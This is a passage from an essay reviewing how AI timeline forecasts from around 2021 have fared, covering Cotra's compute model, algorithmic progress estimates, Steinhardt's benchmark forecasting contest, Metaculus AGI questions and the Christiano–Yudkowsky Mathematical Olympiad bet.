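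Cotra answered in the comments that her computation requirement for a given year allows for researchers inventing new methods. She imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's that starts work that year with as much money as it wants and has two to five years to solve the problem. The requirement is the computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan that works. She called this definition convoluted but had found nothing better after about ten hours of thought. She believed such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation, though she wasn't sure how much more.

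This answers the Go example as Yudkowsky stated it, since a well-funded team in 2006 might have discovered deep learning. It also makes the assumption very hard to check, because nobody can go back and give a 2006 team unlimited money. The estimate of how much the team would have needed is therefore a judgement about how quickly people invent things.

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because old programs still run on new machines. Christiano commissioned experiments comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. He found that modern software could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. The old software running on modern hardware could have won at well under a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware had contributed several times more than software. Better software had halved the computation needed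 every three and a half years on average, which is slower than Cotra assumed.

But the result depends on the level of play. When Christiano asked what it would take to reach the standard of 2015, software looked far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Mark Xu's explanation was that every algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and the gains fall off steeply beyond it. Newer algorithms are only a little better within the old range, but they keep improving with more computation beyond it.

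The chess data therefore support both sides. Progress looks slow and steady if measured by the drop in compute needed to reach an older program's level of play, but enormous if measured by how much compute older methods would need to match a newer program. Cotra took her rate from the first kind of measurement, using the fall in compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program.

### How fast algorithms improved

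Five years later, people could compare her assumption with data. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's model. It asks how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Alexander drew on it in February 2026 for his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He gives these yearly growth rates, from which the assumed growth in computation follows by division:

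| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation fairly closely. They ignored the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the gap in the first row. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total error, measured in powers of ten. At a threefold gain each year, the computation needed for a fixed result halves in under eight months.

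Most of Cotra's evidence suggested a faster rate than the one she chose. She cited the image-recognition study, which found a halving every 16 months, and software for one kind of optimisation problem, which had halved its solving time every 13 months over 21 years. Christiano's summary of an older study covering six fields gave a range of 13 to 36 months, which includes the figure she chose. Choosing a slower rate made the error worse, but even a halving every 16 months would have given only a 1.7-fold gain each year, so most of the error came from the evidence. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy compared with improving the best models. Christiano had found the same difference between 1995 and 2015 chess.

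Critics had questioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress before 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that she based it on one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong inputs. This was a minor point in his critique, which mainly targeted her reliance on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for crucial inputs that should have been ranges. Yudkowsky had mocked the figure for algorithmic progress, suggesting that the model arrived at thirty years because this figure was "tunable".

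### What the corrected model shows

The growth rate matters a great deal in the simplified calculation, which needed about 22 years to cover twelve powers of ten at 3.6-fold a year. At the measured rate,

t = 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 / 1.03 ≈ 11.7 years

which gives 2032 instead of 2042. Correcting algorithmic progress alone gives 13 years, or 2033.

This leaves out the limits in Cotra's full model. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach her thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in 2026. Growth in computation would have to supply the other nine powers of ten, which would take 16 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold a year and move the date to 2036. That growth may not last long enough either. Crox expected the current pace to become hard to sustain around 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The corrected date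 is therefore well before 2050 in either case, but the earliest date depends on both trends continuing without a limit.

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, and used this to work out how much more effective compute full automation would need. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The average across his scenarios was 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2035.

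In the second change, Crox replaced Davidson's requirement with one 5,000 times smaller, based on what existing AI could do. The 2.5% is a rough guess, which he admitted was hard to support with data. The 2030 date still depends on it, so that date can't count as a success for estimates based on the brain.

Alexander concludes that Cotra got the difficult parts right and that one bad input ruined her answer. He thinks her anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have left to go, though he allows that this may have been luck. He also finds that the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date alone as all the anchors weighted together. But he judges Cotra's corrected model by its agreement with what informed people believed in 2026, and they could be wrong too. The model will be properly confirmed only if transformative AI arrives when the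 model predicts.

So far, the evidence favours Cotra's way of accounting for progress more than her anchors. People have been able to measure effective compute, and within two years Hobbhahn used the framework to correct her in the right direction. If current forecasts are roughly correct, Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late. He was also right to distrust the figure for how fast knowledge grows. But he had said that nobody could sensibly graph that growth, and Epoch has since graphed a useful part of it. Better estimates of growth rates don't answer his deeper objection, that nobody knows how much computation AGI requires.

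### The December 2025 exchange

On 20 December 2025 Yudkowsky reopened the dispute, this time over the effect of long timelines on Open Philanthropy's funding. He claimed that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the people who controlled its money expected AI to take more than thirty years and put the chance of "utter AI ruin" below 10%. He asked whether anyone who expected shorter timelines or greater danger had been able to direct substantial sums or had received the organisation's public backing.

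Several people with knowledge of the organisation disputed this. One wrote that many of its staff had expected AI within thirty years and put the risk above 10%. This person also wrote that staff paid extra attention to short timelines because they thought funding could do more good there, and that most of the AI safety money went to such scenarios, though this was an impression rather than a tally of grants. There was firmer evidence that Davidson's report was not a reaction to ChatGPT, though it appeared two months afterwards. Someone who had worked on the model's software said that a working version existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out.

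Yudkowsky answered by citing a contest in which Open Philanthropy had invited people to change its mind. He said all the prize money went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, while events were moving in the opposite direction. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into AI. If that recollection is accurate, it helps both sides a little, since it shows that shorter timelines had influential supporters but that the public didn't hear about them.

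The participants also argued about whose dates looked more accurate in hindsight. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which one participant generously read as a median of late 2028. The same person guessed that Cotra's 2050 median for transformative AI implied a median of about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The midpoint between 2030 and 2056 is 2043, so on those readings Yudkowsky's date will be closer if such an AI arrives before 2043.

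Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and had called her timelines too long only because people insisted that he give a direction. His critic replied that Yudkowsky had publicly objected to 2050 but not to the very early dates others were promoting, and that Cotra would deserve some credit if those dates proved wrong. Yudkowsky said he had long told people to stop trading timelines.

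According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. Alexander supposed in 2026 that it had become earlier still.

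## How the numerical forecasts of 2021 turned out

Nobody can yet say whether Cotra's date for transformative AI or Yudkowsky's expectation that it would come sooner was right, but other AI forecasts from the same period can now be checked. The most informative ones concern benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, hired forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Open Philanthropy paid for the contest.

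### Steinhardt's contest

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the model has to work out the answer instead of choosing from a list. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what happens in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a system classifies images correctly after somebody has altered them to fool it.

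Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. Forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible scores. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. For example, somebody who is 70% sure of a result earns less on average by claiming to be 95% sure.

These were the forecasts and results for the first date, 30 June 2022:

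| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the score. This is a worse failure than missing the median. Even a very good forecaster's median is almost never exactly right, but only one result in ten should land outside the 90% interval. If the four results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more intervals with probability

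1 − 0.9^4 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3 ≈ 5%

They weren't independent, because progress in language models raised both scores, so the two misses count for somewhat less than two separate failures would.

The size of the MATH miss was partly due to timing. The best score was 6.9% in 2021 and stayed at about 7% until Google published a model called Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked too high. But the forecasters had predicted only 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, so after a short delay their June 2023 forecast would have been too low instead.

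Google built Minerva by training an existing language model, PaLM, on more mathematical and technical text, keeping the formulas that web scrapers usually strip out. It had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Having the model solve each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added only seven. Much of the surprise therefore came from better methods, the part of Cotra's model that turned out most wrong.

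When Steinhardt received the forecasts in 2021, he thought those for MATH were too high, and he said so before the results came in. The median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and he wrote that he would be impressed by a system that got more than half the problems right. He also found it hard to believe that accuracy would reach 80% by about 2028, as the forecast trend implied. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

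### Whether the forecasters had an excuse

Steinhardt considered several reasons why the forecasts might have been unusually bad. The 60 to 70 participants were paid little, an average of about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, which could have made their intervals too narrow. And professional forecasters mostly work on geopolitics, so these participants may not have been skilled at predicting AI.

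The limit on width explains at most part of the MMLU miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his entries, complained about the limit in his notes at the time. He later estimated a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without the limit. On MATH he hadn't used the full width available, and he was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have entered any distribution.

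The best evidence against all of these excuses is a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using a tool that put no limit on the distribution. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, and Minerva reached that score four years early.

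A commenter on Steinhardt's results thought that even a score of 80% on MATH by June 2022 had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted to saying so only after seeing the result. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and all of them did badly, so nobody knew how much an easy improvement might add. On an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. The general lesson, that forecasts for new benchmarks should allow for large early gains, seems right to me, though it is much easier to apply in hindsight.

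### The later dates

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour's discussion with his research group, in which they listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each could add. Users of Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' forecasts, answered the same questions, as did Hypermind forecasters in a new round.

| June 2023 | Steinhardt | Metaculus | Hypermind | Result |
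|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 74% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | similar to Steinhardt | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt and Metaculus both did well, and he judged Metaculus slightly better. Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable, but the MMLU result again landed far outside its distribution. Steinhardt had pointed out the problem before the question closed. DeepMind's model Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU as a whole and 54.9% on its science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects. A model that combined the strengths of the two would therefore get

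67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower than that. One participant thought its traders knew less about AI than forecasters elsewhere, and that showing them the current score had pulled their forecasts down.

By June 2023 the MATH score had already passed the 52% that the original contest predicted for 2025. By September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the best models did so well on MATH that it no longer distinguished between them. For the last forecast date, June 2025, the results table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* gives 98.2% for its best model on MATH-500, a newer version of the benchmark, and 93.3% for its best on MMLU. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for that date had been 88% for MATH and 93% for MMLU, so one more year of evidence had removed most of the error on MATH.

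MATH and MMLU may not be typical, however. In a discussion of Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one person argued that human-level AI should be expected sooner because all of Lifland's forecasts had been too slow. A reply cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions that had found weak evidence of the opposite error. That analysis covered 64 resolved questions in July 2021 and was inconclusive, according to a later review on Open Philanthropy's website. Forecasters have since overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected a score of around 90% and that the best models reached about 80%.

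### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a larger sample. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", who have strong records on shorter-run questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

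| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, another language benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

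These forecasters also expected spending on training runs to grow far more slowly than Cotra expected, and her forecast has been much closer to actual spending.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so deferring to the most accurate forecasters would not settle how dangerous AI is. The next large disagreement on timelines between superforecasters and experts will be resolved in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

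### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus users have forecast AGI directly since 2020, on two questions with different criteria. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to do several things that an ordinary college graduate can do, and to be able to explain how it does them. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* mentions answering the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

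The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy on Manifold, a prediction market, has the same title and requires the system to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask it can send text, images and audio. A summary on Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic abilities and high scores on MMLU and on APPS, a programming benchmark. A single system must meet all of these requirements, so it could fail solely because it was bad at robotics. It could also pass every test and still be unable to replace most workers.

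The medians have moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| April 2022 | 2036 | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |

The first three figures come from comments on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). The commenters described the target as four tasks that AI had almost solved, which fits the easier question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the figure for October 2022. The rest come from dated copies of the Metaculus pages. The latest of these is on Longterm Wiki, which also has an undated copy with a forecast of April 2028 for the easier question.

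In 2021, Metaculus users moved their forecast dates later while Cotra's critics were arguing that her date was too late. A chart in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* shows the same shift on the harder question through 2021, then a sharp move to earlier dates in 2022 and 2023. One commenter found the shift to later dates hard to explain, since researchers had published plenty of evidence in 2021 that larger models worked better. Others thought the forecasts were too noisy to say exactly when the trend reversed.

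Neither question has resolved, and Metaculus can score a forecast only when the event happens or the deadline passes, so the fall doesn't show that the 2021 forecasts were wrong. It shows that forecasters changed their minds, and they can change them back, as they partly did on the harder question during 2025. A forecaster who expects to hold an earlier date next year should adopt it now, so a large and steady movement in one direction does suggest that people were slow to react to evidence, though the newer forecasts could still be the mistaken ones.

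Extrapolating the trend in the forecasts was no more accurate. The chart's author fitted a straight line to them and found that the predicted date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. Neither question had resolved by either date.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did make one forecast against each other whose deadline has passed. It was about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for high-school students. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, for at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under the same time limits as human contestants. Yudkowsky gave at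 least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He didn't want the result to depend on the developer having released the system publicly, which an existing challenge required.

In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours each, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The two men's terms were somewhat open to dispute, since Christiano explained on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that "by the end of 2025" came from early in the conversation and that he had meant a system built before the contest. The market still resolved yes, and a commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

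Yudkowsky won, but by an amount that Christiano had worked out in advance. Treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, the credit to each side in bits is

- if AI wins gold, log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- if it doesn't, log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit doubles the weight of one person's judgement relative to the other's. Somebody who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky would now trust him only twice as much. A commenter thought even this change was far too large, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. He was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he didn't think the outcome would be much evidence about the nature of intelligence or about whether AI progress is smooth.

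Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He gave AI only a 4% chance of being able to solve the hardest problems, and said he would update less if it won gold without that ability, as it did. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the systems failed on the one "brutal" problem, and that AI could already solve problems about as hard as the others before the contest. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for the hardest problem, so neither man gained credit from that part of the result.
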